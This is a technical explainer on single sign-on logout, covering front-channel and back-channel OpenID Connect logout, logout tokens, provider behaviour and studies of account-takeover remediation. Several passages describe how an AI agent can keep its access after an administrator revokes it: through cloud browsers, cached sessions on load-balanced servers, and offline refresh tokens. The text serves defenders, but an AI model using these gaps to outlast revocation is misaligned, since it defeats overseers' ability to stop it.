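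Firefox keeps a separate "cookie jar" for each website the user visits instead of blocking all the cookies. Mozilla's *Firefox rolls out Total Cookie Protection by default to more users worldwide* (2022) announced the change that June. When the employee uses payroll directly, its cookie goes into payroll's jar. The payroll frame on the logout page can access only the identity provider's jar, which doesn't contain that cookie.

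Chrome allows third-party cookies by default. Google had planned to block them, at first by 2022, and many websites prepared for the change. *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* (Chavez, 2025) announced on 22 April 2025 that Google would keep its existing approach and would not introduce a separate prompt asking users to choose. Users can still block these cookies in the settings, and Chrome's private-browsing mode, Incognito, blocks them by default. In October 2025 the CMA, the British competition authority, released Google from earlier commitments because the company no longer planned to restrict the cookies.

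Chrome had blocked third-party cookies for 1% of its users in a trial. *PSA* (Lin, 2025), a notice to Chrome's developers, said that Google would restore the cookies for these users, probably by the end of that year. In August 2026, the analytics company Plausible reviewed the browsers' defaults and found that Safari still blocked third-party cookies and Chrome still allowed them outside Incognito.

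The employee's three applications show how these defaults combine with cookie settings. The expenses application shares the domain `example.com` with the identity provider, so its cookie isn't third-party. The table covers the case where each application needs its cookie to find the session, and it omits the exceptions that browsers make for some popular websites.

| Application and its cookie | Chrome | Firefox | Safari |
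|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses, same site as the identity provider | Session ends | Session ends | Session ends |
| Payroll, another site, `SameSite=None` | Session ends | Session continues | Session continues |
| Calendar, another site, no `SameSite` setting | Session continues | Session continues | Session continues |

An organisation that runs everything under one domain can therefore use front-channel logout in all three browsers, but most organisations also use outside services with their own domains. *Client Notifications*, part of Duende Software's documentation for its commercial identity server, lists front-channel logout as one of three methods. In the documentation for an earlier version, Duende warned that methods using cookies in frames "will not work reliably" across several sites and recommended the back channel instead.

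The newer browser features for embedded content don't solve the problem. The Storage Access API is for content that the user interacts with, and Google's *Storage Access API* specifically excludes hidden frames. CHIPS gives embedded content a separate cookie for each site that displays it, but the logout frame needs the cookie that payroll set on its own site. In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) wrote that Google would keep CHIPS and retire Related Website Sets, a scheme for related domains.

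### What the specifications warn about

The OpenID working group knew about these restrictions when it completed the specifications. Jones warns that a logout frame may be unable to access the application's login state, and says developers should include "defensive code" that detects the problem and, where possible, tells the user that the logout failed. Jones leaves out the details because browsers differ and keep changing, but adds that back-channel logout is not known to be affected.

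The problem is hard to detect. Smashing Magazine's *Reliably Detecting Third-Party Cookie Blocking In 2025* (2025) explains that the browser's built-in check, `navigator.cookieEnabled`, can return `true` inside a frame even when the browser is blocking cookies there. A missing cookie is also ambiguous, because the browser may have withheld it or the user may already have logged out, which the specification counts as success.

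Session Management can also repeatedly interrupt a session that is still valid, a more visible failure than a missed logout. If the identity provider's frame can't read its cookie, it may return `changed` for every check. De Medeiros and colleagues warn that the application could then start an endless series of silent logins.

*Single sign-out (Front-channel logout URL) not working on client-side applications*, a developer's report from April 2025 (Biffi, 2025), describes the more common, silent failure in applications that used Microsoft's Azure AD B2C as their identity provider. Logout worked for server-side applications that set `SameSite=None`. In an application that ran in the browser, the logout frame loaded but couldn't reach the cookies, and the user stayed logged in.

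### No dependable confirmation

Even if every browser allowed third-party cookies, the identity provider couldn't confirm that the logout had worked. A SAML application is supposed to answer each logout request with a status, but OpenID Connect Front-Channel Logout defines no reply from the frame to the identity provider. Browsers also prevent the logout page from reading the frame's contents, because the frame comes from a different site. The page can detect that a frame has finished loading, but this also happens when the application returns an error page.

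The browser's return to the first application doesn't show that the other applications have ended their sessions. Jones and colleagues say that the identity provider sends the browser back after it has finished notifying the applications. With front-channel logout, "finished" may mean only that the frames have loaded or that the identity provider has stopped waiting for them. Payroll may still be open when the employee returns to the expenses application, and neither the employee nor the identity provider will have received an error.

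The browser may also crash or hang, or the employee may close the tab, before the frames have loaded. Authagonal's *Front-Channel Logout*, the documentation for a small open-source identity server, describes the method as a single best-effort attempt without a retry. Once the page is gone, the identity provider has no way to try again through the browser.

### Only the browser that loads the page

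Front-channel logout suits someone who is leaving a shared computer. The logout page loads in the browser that holds the cookies, so an application can clear them even if it keeps no session records on its server, which SAML's SOAP messages couldn't do. The browser can also reach an application behind a company firewall when the identity provider's server can't. With `sid`, the application can end the session on the shared computer and leave the user's phone logged in. Authagonal recommends that most applications use both channels, the back channel to notify the server and the front channel to clean up the browser.

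An administrator who wants to stop an AI agent is usually at a different computer from the one running the agent's browser. Suppose the agent is logged in to a payroll application through a cloud browser, and the administrator ends its session at the identity provider. The identity provider's logout page doesn't open in the cloud browser, so the payroll application's logout frame doesn't load there. The agent's payroll cookie remains, and the application continues to accept it.

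As with SAML redirects, the administrator can't log the agent out from the administrator's own browser, and loading the logout page there could log the administrator out instead. A script on a server can't easily replace the agent's browser either. HID Global's *End Session Endpoint*, the documentation for another identity product, says that its logout endpoint is meant to run in a browser, not from a back-end service.

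Session Management doesn't solve this problem either. The identity provider's frame compares values stored in the agent's browser, but the administrator has changed only a record on the identity provider's server. The frame can keep returning `unchanged` until the browser's stored login state changes.

Front-channel logout reaches an agent that works in the person's own browser, but not cookies that the agent has imported into another browser. Those copies stay valid if the application's logout page only deletes cookies.

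Someone who still controls the agent's browser could open the logout page in it, and the frames' requests would then include the agent's cookies. Neither an administrator who has lost control of that browser nor the identity provider's server can open the page there.

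## OpenID Connect back-channel logout between servers

In back-channel logout, the identity provider's server sends a signed message, called a logout token, directly to each application's server, and the application ends the session. Because this doesn't depend on the user's browser, an administrator can log out a person or an AI agent working on another computer, as long as the application can receive the message and identify the session it refers to.

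Jones and Bradley (2023) define the message and the reply in *OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout 1.0 incorporating errata set 1*, a corrected edition of a specification from September 2022. They write that the back channel can be more reliable than the browser but can also take developers more work. A message between servers arrives without the cookies that a front-channel logout page can clear, so the application has to find the session from the message alone and end it with its own code.

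### Registration and the list of visited applications

An application can register an address for logout messages, `backchannel_logout_uri`, with the identity provider. It can also declare that it needs a session ID in every message (`backchannel_logout_session_required`). The identity provider publishes whether it supports back-channel logout and whether it can supply session IDs. All these settings are optional, and an application that registers no address gets no logout token.

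Suppose the employee has again logged in to the expenses application, the payroll system and the calendar. The identity provider needs a list of all three before it can contact them. If an administrator ends the session from another computer, the provider can't get that list from a "visited sites" cookie, because the cookie is in the employee's browser. Ping Identity's *Backchannel logout* explains that PingAM, the company's access-management server, keeps the list in its own record of the session. The provider should preferably contact the applications in parallel, so that a slow one doesn't delay the rest.

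### The logout token, field by field

Suppose an administrator ends the employee's session at ten in the morning. The identity provider creates a separate logout token for each application. The one for payroll could contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "payroll",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796464920,
  "jti": "7f3c91d2",
  "sub": "248289761001",
  "sid": "08a5019c",
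  "events": {
    "http://schemas.openid.net/event/backchannel-logout": {}
  }
}
```

Like an ID token, a logout token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a set of named fields with a digital signature.

| Field | Meaning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The identity provider that issued the token | Required |
| `aud` | The application it is for | Required |
| `iat` | The time of issue, in seconds since the start of 1970 | Required |
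| `exp` | The time after which the application must refuse it | Required |
| `jti` | A unique identifier for this token | Required |
| `events` | A marker that makes this a logout token | Required |
| `sub` | The account | The token needs `sub`, `sid` or both |
| `sid` | The session | The token needs `sub`, `sid` or both |
| `nonce` | A random value from a login request | Forbidden |

The identity provider must sign the logout token with the same keys it uses for ID tokens. Without a signature, anyone who knew payroll's logout address could keep logging its users out. The token's format is compatible with the Security Event Token, which the newer Shared Signals framework uses to report other security events.

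The original specification recommended short expiry times for logout tokens but left `exp` out of its list of fields, as a developer named Michael pointed out in *Expiration of Logout Tokens for Back-Channel Logout*, an issue filed with the OpenID working group. The working group at first thought it was too late to require an expiry time, then added it as a correction. Providers that follow the earlier text may still leave it out, and the sample token in Ory's *OIDC logout*, the documentation for another identity product, has none. When a token has no expiry time, the application has to set its own limit. Red Hat's *Back-channel logout*, written for developers who use the Java framework Quarkus, suggests accepting such a token for ten seconds after its time of issue.

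A short token lifetime matters because someone who captured a token could send it again. If the token covered the whole account, resending it would log the employee out of a session that had just begun. Jones and Bradley advise a limit of two minutes, although the sample token in their specification lasts an hour.

### Why a logout token must not contain a nonce

An application can include a random value, called a nonce, in its login request. The identity provider copies the nonce into the ID token, and the application checks it to make sure that the token belongs to the login it requested.

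A logout token looks much like an ID token. The same issuer signs it with the same keys for the same application, and it often names the same account. An attacker who obtained one could put it in a forged login response to try to convince payroll that the employee had just logged in. Logout tokens must not contain a nonce, so if payroll sent a nonce with its login request, it won't find that value in the token and will reject the login.

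The ban on nonces in logout tokens doesn't protect an application that doesn't use nonces, and OpenID Connect doesn't require them in the authorization code flow. Jones and Bradley also recommend a type label, `logout+jwt`, in the token's header. They warn that an application that requires the label wouldn't work with most existing systems, which send tokens without it.

### Ending one session or all of them

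As in front-channel logout, a `sid` lets payroll end the session on the employee's laptop and leave the phone logged in. If the token contains only `sub`, payroll should end every session for the account.

The account-wide form suits a stolen account because the administrator may not know which session is the thief's. A `sid` is more useful for stopping an AI agent that works under an employee's account, but only if the agent logged in separately and the administrator can tell its session from the employee's.

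Many logout tokens identify both the user (`sub`) and the session (`sid`), and applications handle these tokens differently. According to Spring's *OIDC Logout*, the Java security library Spring Security ends only the matching session if the token contains a `sid`, and otherwise ends all of the user's sessions in that application. The server component described in Duende Software's *BFF Back-Channel Logout Endpoint* also ends one session by default, but developers can set it to end them all. A participant in the working group issue *backchannel logout spec doesn't have requirement that 'sid' in id_token & logout_token match* described an application that ends all of a user's sessions whatever `sid` it receives. An administrator who sends a token for a user's laptop session therefore can't assume that the user's phone will stay logged in.

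Identity providers also assign session IDs differently. Auth0, a commercial identity provider, gives all the applications in one login session the same `sid`, according to its *OIDC Back-Channel Logout*. PingAM gives each application a different one. An investigator tracing an agent across several applications can search their logs for one value with Auth0, but needs a list of values with PingAM.

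### The request and the reply

The identity provider sends the token in an HTTP POST request. Payroll then has to do the following:

1. Check the signature, issuer, audience and times as it would for an ID token.
2. Check that the token contains `sub` or `sid`, has the logout marker in `events` and has no `nonce`.
3. Optionally, check that it hasn't recently received the same `jti`, and that the issuer, account and session match an ID token from a current or recent session.
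4. Find the session or sessions and clear everything stored for them.
5. Reply with HTTP 200 if the logout succeeded, or with HTTP 400 if the token was invalid or the logout failed.

The identity provider therefore gets a response from each application, which front-channel logout can't provide. PingOne Advanced Identity Cloud, Ping Identity's hosted service, records every response and any requests that time out in an audit log, according to Ping Identity's *Backchannel logout*. An administrator can see in the log that the payroll application confirmed the logout and the calendar application didn't respond.

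A 200 response is the application's own report that logout succeeded, and the identity provider cannot check it. Payroll also sends 200 if its records show that the employee had already logged out. A 400 could mean that the token was faulty, in which case resending it would be pointless, or that payroll's database was briefly down. Payroll may add a description of the error, but Jones and Bradley intend it for people debugging the system, not for software to act on.

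The identity provider should repeat a request only if it suspects a temporary fault, such as a network outage, and should wait first to avoid overwhelming the application. The specification sets no number of attempts and no deadline. IBM's *Single logout for OIDC applications* warns that IBM Verify is not required to retry or to ensure that the application clears its session.

A retry can also produce a misleading failure. Suppose payroll ends the session but its reply is lost in the network. The identity provider sends the same token again, and payroll recognises the `jti` as a repeat and returns 400, so the log shows a failed logout for a session that has ended. If the outage lasts longer than the token's two-minute lifetime, the provider needs to issue a new token anyway.

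### What the application has to build

When an employee logs in, the payroll application creates a session with its own identifier. The logout token doesn't contain that identifier, so the application needs an index that maps the identity provider's `sid` and `sub` to its own sessions. Spring Security builds this index at login, and Auth0 tells developers to do the same.

If an application has no such code, the logout token has no effect. *OIDC backchannel logout*, a feature request for the code-hosting service GitLab, describes a user who could keep working in GitLab after an administrator logged them out in the identity provider Keycloak, because the GitLab session was still valid.

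An application can also have trouble ending a session it has found. Java's standard web interface gives Spring Security no direct access to the store of sessions, so Spring Security sends a logout request to itself for each session, using that session's cookie. By default, these requests name the cookie `JSESSIONID`, but Spring Session, a related library for storing sessions, uses `SESSION`. A developer who combines the two has to change the setting, or the logout won't find the session.

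An application that keeps the whole session in an encrypted or signed cookie has no server-side record to delete, which is also a problem for SAML logout over SOAP. The application needs a shared deny list of sessions it must no longer accept, and it has to check that list on every request.

express-openid-connect, Auth0's library for applications written in Node.js, works like this:

1. It receives a valid logout token and makes one entry for the `sid` and another for the `sub`. By default, the entries last as long as a session can.
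2. At every request from a logged-in user, it looks for an entry that matches the session's `sid` or `sub`.
3. If it finds one, it invalidates the session and clears the cookie.
4. When the user logs in again, it removes the `sub` entry, which would otherwise end the new session immediately.

Because the library checks for either entry, a token that contains both fields can log the employee out on the phone as well as on the laptop. The fourth step has a more serious consequence when someone has stolen a cookie. Suppose the administrator sends a token with only `sub`, to end every session on the account. When the employee logs in again a few minutes later, the library removes the entry. If the thief kept the old cookie, it may then work again until it expires, because the deny list no longer has an entry that matches it.

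Developers can replace the library's default checks with a safer one that records the time of the logout and refuses any session for that account that began earlier. This check would accept the employee's new session while still rejecting the thief's old cookie.

### A logout that reaches one server out of three

Large applications run on several servers, and a load balancer passes each request to one of them. Suppose payroll has three servers, A, B and C, which store sessions and the index in a shared database. To save time, each server keeps a copy of a session in its own memory for five minutes after reading it. Server C read the employee's session at 9:58.

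| Time | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The logout token reaches server B | B deletes the session from the database and replies 200 |
| 10:00:05 | A request with the employee's cookie reaches server A | A finds no session and asks for a login |
| 10:00:10 | Another request with the same cookie reaches server C | C finds its own copy and accepts the request |
| 10:03:00 | C's copy expires | C refuses later requests |

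The identity provider recorded a successful logout at 10:00, but payroll accepted the cookie until 10:03. Load balancers often send all of one browser's requests to the same server. If an AI agent's requests all went to server C, the agent could work without interruption until 10:03. If C restarted its five-minute timer at every request, a busy agent could continue for much longer.

B could prevent this by making the other servers delete their copies before it replies. Alternatively, every server could check a shared deny list, which adds one lookup to each request.

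The outcome is worse if the servers don't share the index. By default, Spring Security keeps its index in the memory of a single server, and Spring suggests using a database when an application runs on several servers. Without that change, the employee might log in through A and the logout token might arrive at B, which has no entry for the session. B could treat the employee as already logged out and reply 200, while the session on A stayed open. Auth0 tells applications to reject tokens with a session ID they don't recognise. B would then reply 400, so the identity provider would at least have an error to log.

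### Refresh tokens and offline access

The specification recommends revoking refresh tokens on logout unless they carry offline access, in which case they "normally SHOULD NOT be revoked". It gives no rule for access tokens.

The exception protects programs that have to keep working after the user logs out. Red Hat, which sells a supported version of Keycloak, gives a regular data backup as an example in *Managing user sessions*. If logging out revoked the backup program's token, an employee who logged out in the evening would stop that night's backup.

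The same rule lets an unattended AI agent keep running after logout. Suppose the employee has given an agent offline access so that it can prepare payroll reports overnight. The administrator ends the employee's session at ten, and payroll closes the browser session. When the agent's access token expires, the agent presents its refresh token to the identity provider and receives a new access token, so it keeps its access even though every system has followed the specification.

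In Keycloak, a refresh token with offline access, which Red Hat calls an offline token, remains valid after logout as long as the program uses it at least once every 30 days. It has no final expiry date unless an administrator turns on a maximum lifetime, which defaults to 60 days. To stop the agent earlier, either the administrator or the employee has to revoke the offline token itself, which the employee can do from the account management page.

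Keycloak's developers disagreed about whether logout should leave these tokens alone. In *Logout of offline session logic*, Mlnarik (2021) asked the project's mailing list why logging out an offline session also ended the ordinary session, while logging out the ordinary session did not end the offline one. Pedro Igor Silva replied that the two served different purposes. Sebastian Schuster then explained that his company, Bosch.IO, used Keycloak with an outside identity provider. When a user changed their password at that provider, perhaps because someone had stolen it, the provider could send Keycloak only one logout request and had no information about whether any offline tokens existed. Schuster wanted that request to end everything, including any offline tokens, and Silva agreed that this made sense for such a setup.

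Schuster's case is stronger for emergencies, but the specification defines no standard way for a logout token to signal that offline tokens must also be revoked. A note in an earlier draft left open whether to add an explicit signal. The working group deleted the note before publication without adding one, as the issue *revoking offline_access refresh tokens* records. Keycloak has since added its own signal, which other products are not required to support. According to Red Hat's *Server Administration Guide*, an administrator can have Keycloak include a `revoke_offline_access` event in its logout tokens, and Keycloak revokes offline sessions when it receives one.

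Even refresh tokens issued without offline access can survive logout if nobody revokes them. The rule on revoking them appears among the application's duties, although the identity provider is what accepts or refuses a refresh token. Authlete, whose software other organisations use to build identity providers, states in *OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout 1.0* that its function for creating logout tokens doesn't automatically revoke other tokens. The organisation has to revoke them separately. If it forgets, payroll receives a correct logout token, but the identity provider still accepts the employee's refresh tokens.

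Revoking an agent's refresh token in Auth0 doesn't end the login session or make Auth0 send a logout token, as Auth0's *Revoking Refresh Token does Not Trigger Backchannel Session Logout* explains.

An agent with its own account may have no session to log out of. Such agents often use the client credentials grant, in which a program obtains an access token with its own secret, without a user. *Support for OIDC back-channel logout*, from the documentation for Airlock, another identity product, excludes this grant from back-channel logout, along with token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. By default, Keycloak creates no lasting session for such an agent, and the `sid` in its tokens is usually empty. A logout token then can't identify a session to end, so the administrator has to disable the agent's account or secret and wait for its last access token to expire.

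### Applications that the message cannot reach

The identity provider's server must be able to connect to the application's logout address. If a payroll application runs on a company's internal network and the identity provider is a public cloud service, the company's firewall will block the logout request. The company can use front-channel logout instead, or configure the firewall to let only the provider's logout requests through. Auth0 publishes the IP addresses it sends logout requests from, so that applications can accept them only from those addresses.

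Applications without a server of their own cannot receive the message. Jones and Bradley also warn that some products can log out native applications, such as phone apps, while others can log out only web applications.

Back-channel logout can also fail when one identity provider relies on another. Suppose a contractor's identity provider accepts logins from the employer's, and a project tracker accepts logins from the contractor's. The employer's provider can send a logout token to the contractor's, but the tracker will receive one only if the contractor's provider sends its own. The specification describes this as "desirable" but doesn't require it. PingOne Advanced Identity Cloud can send logout tokens to applications, but it doesn't support back-channel logout when it relies on another identity provider. If the contractor used it, the user's session in the tracker would stay open after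 the employer's provider sent its logout token.

### Which products send logout tokens, and when

The specification defines the logout message but doesn't list the events that must trigger it. Rekkas (2020), in *OP-Initiated Logout without User Involvement*, asked the OpenID mailing list for guidance on behalf of Ory, whose customers wanted logout tokens sent when a user changed their password or an administrator banned them. Products differ in which events trigger the message.

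Auth0 offers back-channel logout only to customers on an Enterprise plan, and turns it on when an application registers an address. By default, Auth0 sends a logout token only if an application or an outside identity provider started the logout. According to Auth0's *OIDC Back-Channel Logout Initiators*, password changes, deleted accounts, expired sessions and revoked sessions must each be selected, or the application can subscribe to all events at once. Under the default settings, an administrator who revokes an agent's session therefore ends it at Auth0 without notifying the applications. Auth0 also queues its requests, which can delay them when the system is busy.

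Keycloak uses the back channel for an application only if the front-channel option is off. If the application has no back-channel address, Keycloak can send a message in its own older format instead. If the administrator hasn't set up an address for that either, Keycloak sends nothing. Red Hat's *SSO protocols* recommends the back channel over the front channel as more reliable and secure.

Keycloak also has a button that signs out every user at once. Users in the forum thread *Backchannel logout not being called when using Sign out all Session in Keycloak* reported that it sent no logout tokens to their applications, although signing out a single session did. One participant had trouble with single users too. Another, for whom single logouts worked, believed the button's behaviour was intentional and calculated that if 500,000 users each had three applications open, Keycloak would have to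 send 1.5 million requests, which would take five minutes even at 5,000 a second. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the button for the worst emergencies notifies fewer applications than an ordinary logout does. According to Red Hat, the button notifies applications that use Keycloak's adapter, software for connecting to it, and doesn't revoke access tokens already in use.

authentik, an open-source identity provider, goes further in its defaults. According to authentik's *Front-channel and back-channel logout*, it sends a logout token when an administrator deletes a session or deactivates an account. The feature has been in preview since version 2025.8. At the other end of the range, SecureAuth's *Troubleshooting* guide states that the SecureAuth Identity Platform doesn't support the specification and that no full workaround exists.

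| Identity provider | What triggers a logout token by default | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Auth0 | Logout that an application or outside identity provider starts | Enterprise plan only; other triggers need selecting |
| Keycloak | Logout by the user, or by an administrator for one session | Users report no tokens after signing out everyone |
| PingOne Advanced Identity Cloud | Logout, expiry, or an administrator's action | Needs sessions stored on the server |
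| authentik | Logout, expiry, session deletion or account deactivation | Preview feature |
| Duende IdentityServer | The end of a session, typically by logout | Expiry triggers a token only if someone turns this on |
| SecureAuth Identity Platform | Nothing | No support for the specification |

Back-channel logout requires support in the application as well as at the identity provider. Spring Security's back-channel logout endpoint is off until a developer enables it, and Duende's component for applications requires server-side sessions, which the developer also has to turn on. An administrator can test the whole process by logging in to an application with a trial account, ending that session at the identity provider, and then trying to use the application with the old cookie.

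## A test of 95 services after an account takeover

In 2018, Ghasemisharif and colleagues tested 95 popular consumer services to see whether a user could remove an intruder who had got in through the user's hijacked Facebook account. At 71 of them, nothing the researchers tried worked.

The results are eight years old, and some of the services have probably changed since. The tests also took place four years before OpenID Connect's back-channel logout became final. The results are still useful because the researchers tried each remedy separately, showing which actions ended an application session and which didn't.

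### Six remedies, one at a time

The researchers tested 29 of the 500 most visited websites and 66 popular iPhone apps, all of which accepted Facebook logins. They opened an account at each service through Facebook, then entered it as the intruder, which gave the intruder a separate session. Next, acting as the owner, they tried one remedy and checked whether the intruder still had access. They repeated the takeover before trying the next remedy.

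The table shows how the six remedies worked at the dating app Tinder and the local business review site Yelp. The researchers published individual results for 15 services, and the last column gives the number of those where each remedy locked the intruder out completely.

| What the owner did | Tinder | Yelp | Worked at (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged out of Facebook | Intruder stayed | Intruder stayed | 4 |
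| Logged out of the service | Intruder stayed | Intruder stayed | 0 |
| Changed the Facebook password | Intruder locked out | Intruder stayed | 9 |
| Changed the password at the service | Not available | Intruder locked out | 3 |
| Withdrew the service's permission at Facebook | Intruder locked out | Intruder stayed | 7 |
| Ended all sessions at the service | Not available | Not available | 0 (only one offered it) |

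Changing the Facebook password would have removed the intruder from Tinder but not from Yelp, where only a new Yelp password worked. Nothing on either service's login page would have led the account owner to expect this difference.

The results also assume a careful account owner. The default choice after a Facebook password change didn't affect the intruder, so the researchers always chose to log out of all active sessions.

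Logging out of the service failed everywhere because the owner and the intruder had separate sessions, and the owner's logout ended only the owner's session. Logging out of Facebook also failed, except with four phone apps. An intruder who was already inside a service didn't need Facebook again until the service's own cookie expired, and only five of the 29 websites had sessions short enough for that to matter. One of the four apps, Hookup, normally asked for a new Facebook login before giving access, which may explain why logging out of Facebook worked there.

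An AI agent that works in its own browser is in the same position as the intruder.

### How many services offered a way out

Of the 95 services, only ten (six websites and four apps) had some form of session management. Ghasemisharif and colleagues concluded that at these ten, the owner could remove the intruder by changing the Facebook password and ending all sessions at both Facebook and the service. The other 85, or 89.5%, gave the owner no way to end active sessions, though 14 of these appear among the services where some other remedy had an effect. At the remaining 71, or 74.7% of the total, the owner had no remedy.

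Even this count makes the services look better than they were. At Goodreads, withdrawing permission and ending all sessions removed the intruder from the website but not from the phone app. At Kayak, the intruder could still read part of the account whatever the owner did. The published results for Cartwheel, a shopping app, show no remedy that worked at all.

An account owner would also have had trouble finding out that a remedy had failed, because none of the 95 services notified people about other devices or active sessions. Only the ten services with session management could show a list of them.

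The owner would have had to repeat the work at every service that accepted the Facebook account. The researchers found Facebook login on 42,232 of the million most popular websites. Checking only the services the owner remembered joining would not have been enough, because the intruder might have opened accounts in the owner's name at others.

### The proposed "single sign-off"

Ghasemisharif and colleagues proposed an addition to OpenID Connect that would let the owner do all of this with one action. They called it single sign-off and left building it for later work. It would go like this:

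1. The owner regains control of the account at the identity provider and starts single sign-off. The identity provider requires a new password and, if the account uses one, a second factor.
2. The identity provider ends all its own sessions for the account, on every device.
3. It looks up the applications that have used the account, withdraws their permission, revokes their refresh tokens and sends each one a signed revocation token.
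4. Each application ends all of the account's sessions and invalidates its access tokens. Nobody can use the account there until the owner logs in again through the identity provider. If the application has passwords of its own, the owner must also set a new one.
5. An application that is itself an identity provider sends revocation tokens to the applications that rely on it.

The revocation token resembles the logout token used in back-channel logout, but it has no field for a session ID, so an application can't use it to end one session and keep the rest.

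| | Single sign-off | Back-channel logout |
|---|---|---|
| Application sessions | All of them | One or all |
| Refresh tokens | All revoked | Revoked, normally except those with offline access |
| Access tokens | Invalidated | No rule |
| Password at the application | Owner must replace it | Unchanged |
| Passing the logout on to further applications | Part of the protocol | Desirable |

The detailed design has two problems with expiry times. Under this design, the identity provider must notify every application that has received an ID token, unless that token has expired. An ID token can expire within minutes, while the application session it started may last for weeks. An identity provider that followed this rule literally would skip most of the sessions that single sign-off is supposed to end. The researchers' general description has no such exception, and a working version would have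 to follow that description instead.

The revocation token's expiry time is always 0, which in this format means the start of 1970. This should stop anyone from using the token to log in. But the researchers also tell applications to check it by the ordinary rules for ID tokens, which reject expired tokens, so developers would have to skip the expiry check for revocation tokens.

Single sign-off also wouldn't remove every intruder. Five of the 29 websites let an intruder link a second Facebook account, which the intruder controlled, to the victim's account there. A revocation token for the victim's Facebook account doesn't break that link, and the researchers said no application should allow such links.

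An intruder could also start single sign-off to lock the owner out. Ghasemisharif and colleagues replied that the intruder would have no incentive to do this, since they would lose access too, and that a temporary lockout was better for the owner than a continuing intrusion. Their reply is convincing if the intruder wants to keep reading the account, but less so if the intruder only wants to cause trouble.

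### One emergency button or several kinds of logout

Back-channel logout was still a draft when Ghasemisharif and colleagues wrote their paper. They considered it much needed and close to their own design, but objected that it had too many options. They argued that developers often misunderstand security mechanisms, so a new one should have as few variants as possible. An owner choosing between several kinds of logout might pick one that left the intruder logged in.

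They saw the same problem in the draft's treatment of offline access. An intruder might stay in the account by using offline-access refresh tokens that survived logout. Adding a revocation signal for these tokens to the standard, however, would give developers another option they could implement incorrectly.

Later products support the concern about inconsistency, since they differ in which sessions they end when they receive the same logout token.

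In *Measurement of Remediation for Compromised User Account of Web Single Sign-On (SSO)*, Nam and Choi (2021) wanted identity providers to end application sessions only when someone had taken over the account. Otherwise they would keep sessions open, for the user's convenience and to limit the load on the systems. The researchers accepted that ending one session might be useful in normal operation. However, people need to do this every day, for example when they leave a library computer but want to stay logged in on their phone.

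These needs conflict only if one button has to serve both. During a takeover, having to choose which sessions to end is a burden. *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (2023), a survey of the recovery advice that websites publish, points out that users told to log out of unknown sessions have to work out which ones are the intruder's. Advice to sign out everywhere avoids that problem, but it was among the less common instructions in the survey. A separate emergency action that ends every session would give the owner the complete logout that single sign-off is meant to provide, while ordinary logout could still let users choose which sessions to end.

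### Other identity providers

The 2018 study tested only Facebook logins, so Facebook itself might have caused the results. In 2020, Nam and Choi examined 26 identity providers, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, and 133 applications that accepted their logins. They signed in as an intruder at the identity provider and at an application, then changed the account as its owner and checked both of the intruder's sessions. They tried 25 kinds of change, such as setting a new password, setting a new phone number or closing the account, wherever the identity provider offered them.

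Only one of the 25 changes made at identity providers ended any application sessions. That change was deleting an account at Fanbyte, which provided logins only for its sister sites and shared a user database with them.

The identity providers did better with their own sessions. A password change ended the intruder's session at 19 of the 26. Deleting the account ended it at 11 of the 16 where Nam and Choi could test this. At the others, deletion could shut the owner out while the intruder's session kept working. The Korean login service T ID told users that changing their username would log them out of all services, but the intruder's session stayed open.

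To make such failures visible, Nam and Choi suggested that each application reply to a logout request with the identifiers of the sessions it had ended. The identity provider could then look for any that were missing. This list would be more informative than the success code in back-channel logout, though the identity provider would still have to trust it.

### An automated test of withdrawn permission

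Three of the 2018 researchers later automated one of the six remedies, withdrawing an application's permission at Facebook, so that they could test many more websites. *Towards Automated Auditing for Account and Session Management Flaws in Single Sign-On* (Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis, 2022) describes a program that logged in to each site through Facebook, saved the site's cookies, withdrew the permission, and then presented the cookies again every day for ten days. The researchers left the permission in place for a second group of logins to see which sessions would have expired anyway.

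At 470 sites, the program could tell whether it was logged in. The cookies stopped working after the withdrawal at 68 of them, but the second group showed that 60 of these sessions had expired on their own. Only eight sites, or 1.7% of the 470, ended the session because of the withdrawal. At 318 sites, the cookies still worked ten days later.

In the 2018 test, the same remedy worked at seven of 95 services. All seven were phone apps, while the 2022 test covered websites, so its lower rate doesn't show that services had become worse.

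Facebook supplies software that lets a site check whether its access token is still valid. Of the 470 sites, 196 had started this software, but Ghasemisharif and colleagues found no link between using it and ending the session. The site's developer still has to write the code that logs the user out when the token becomes invalid.

Waiting for the session to expire didn't help much either. In a separate experiment on 424 sites, 48% still accepted their cookies 40 days after login, and 179 still did after 70 days. The researchers also repeated the withdrawal test by hand at 50 sites with Google logins and 50 with Apple logins. Each site responded as it had with Facebook, which again suggests the applications were the cause.

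### Logout and password changes without single sign-on

Some services can't reliably end even the session the user is logging out of. *Measuring Web Session Security at Scale* (Calzavara, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) reports an automated test of 6,124 popular websites. The test program logged in with publicly shared passwords, then found and clicked the logout button. At 469 sites, or 8%, logout didn't end the session on the server, so a copy of the cookie would have remained valid. At 230 sites, or 4%, logout left sensitive information in the browser, where the next person to use the computer could find it.

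The 8% can't be compared directly with the 89.5% from 2018. Calzavara and colleagues tested whether logout ended the user's own session, while the 2018 figure concerns sessions someone else had opened. Their sample also leaned towards sites where an account has little personal value, because people rarely share passwords for banks or online shops.

How an application stores its sessions affects how easily it can end them. In *Behind the Curtain*, Bozzolan, Calzavara and colleagues examined the code of 1,189 open-source web applications in 2025. Of these, 882 used the Django framework, which keeps session records on the server by default. The other 307 used Flask, which by default puts the session in a signed cookie, so the server has no record to delete. The study didn't measure logout, but it found that 62 of the Flask applications had their signing key written into publicly available code.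 If a running application used one of these keys, anyone who copied the key could forge a new session cookie after every logout.

The newest figures concern password changes and come from *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update* (2025). Krause, Suray and colleagues opened accounts on 111 leading websites between September 2024 and February 2025, and two researchers separately changed and reset the password on each site that allowed it. After a change, eight of 96 sites ended all sessions, and another 12 ended some but kept the user's own. After a reset, seven of 109 sites ended all sessions, and another four ended some but kept the user's own.

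These counts may be too low, because Krause and colleagues recorded whether a site told the user that sessions would end and so missed any site that ended them without saying so. Another 21 sites logged the researchers out after a password change without warning, and some of those may have ended other sessions too. Still, a user who sees no message can't know whether an intruder is gone. Of the 96 sites, 34 sent no notice that the password had changed.

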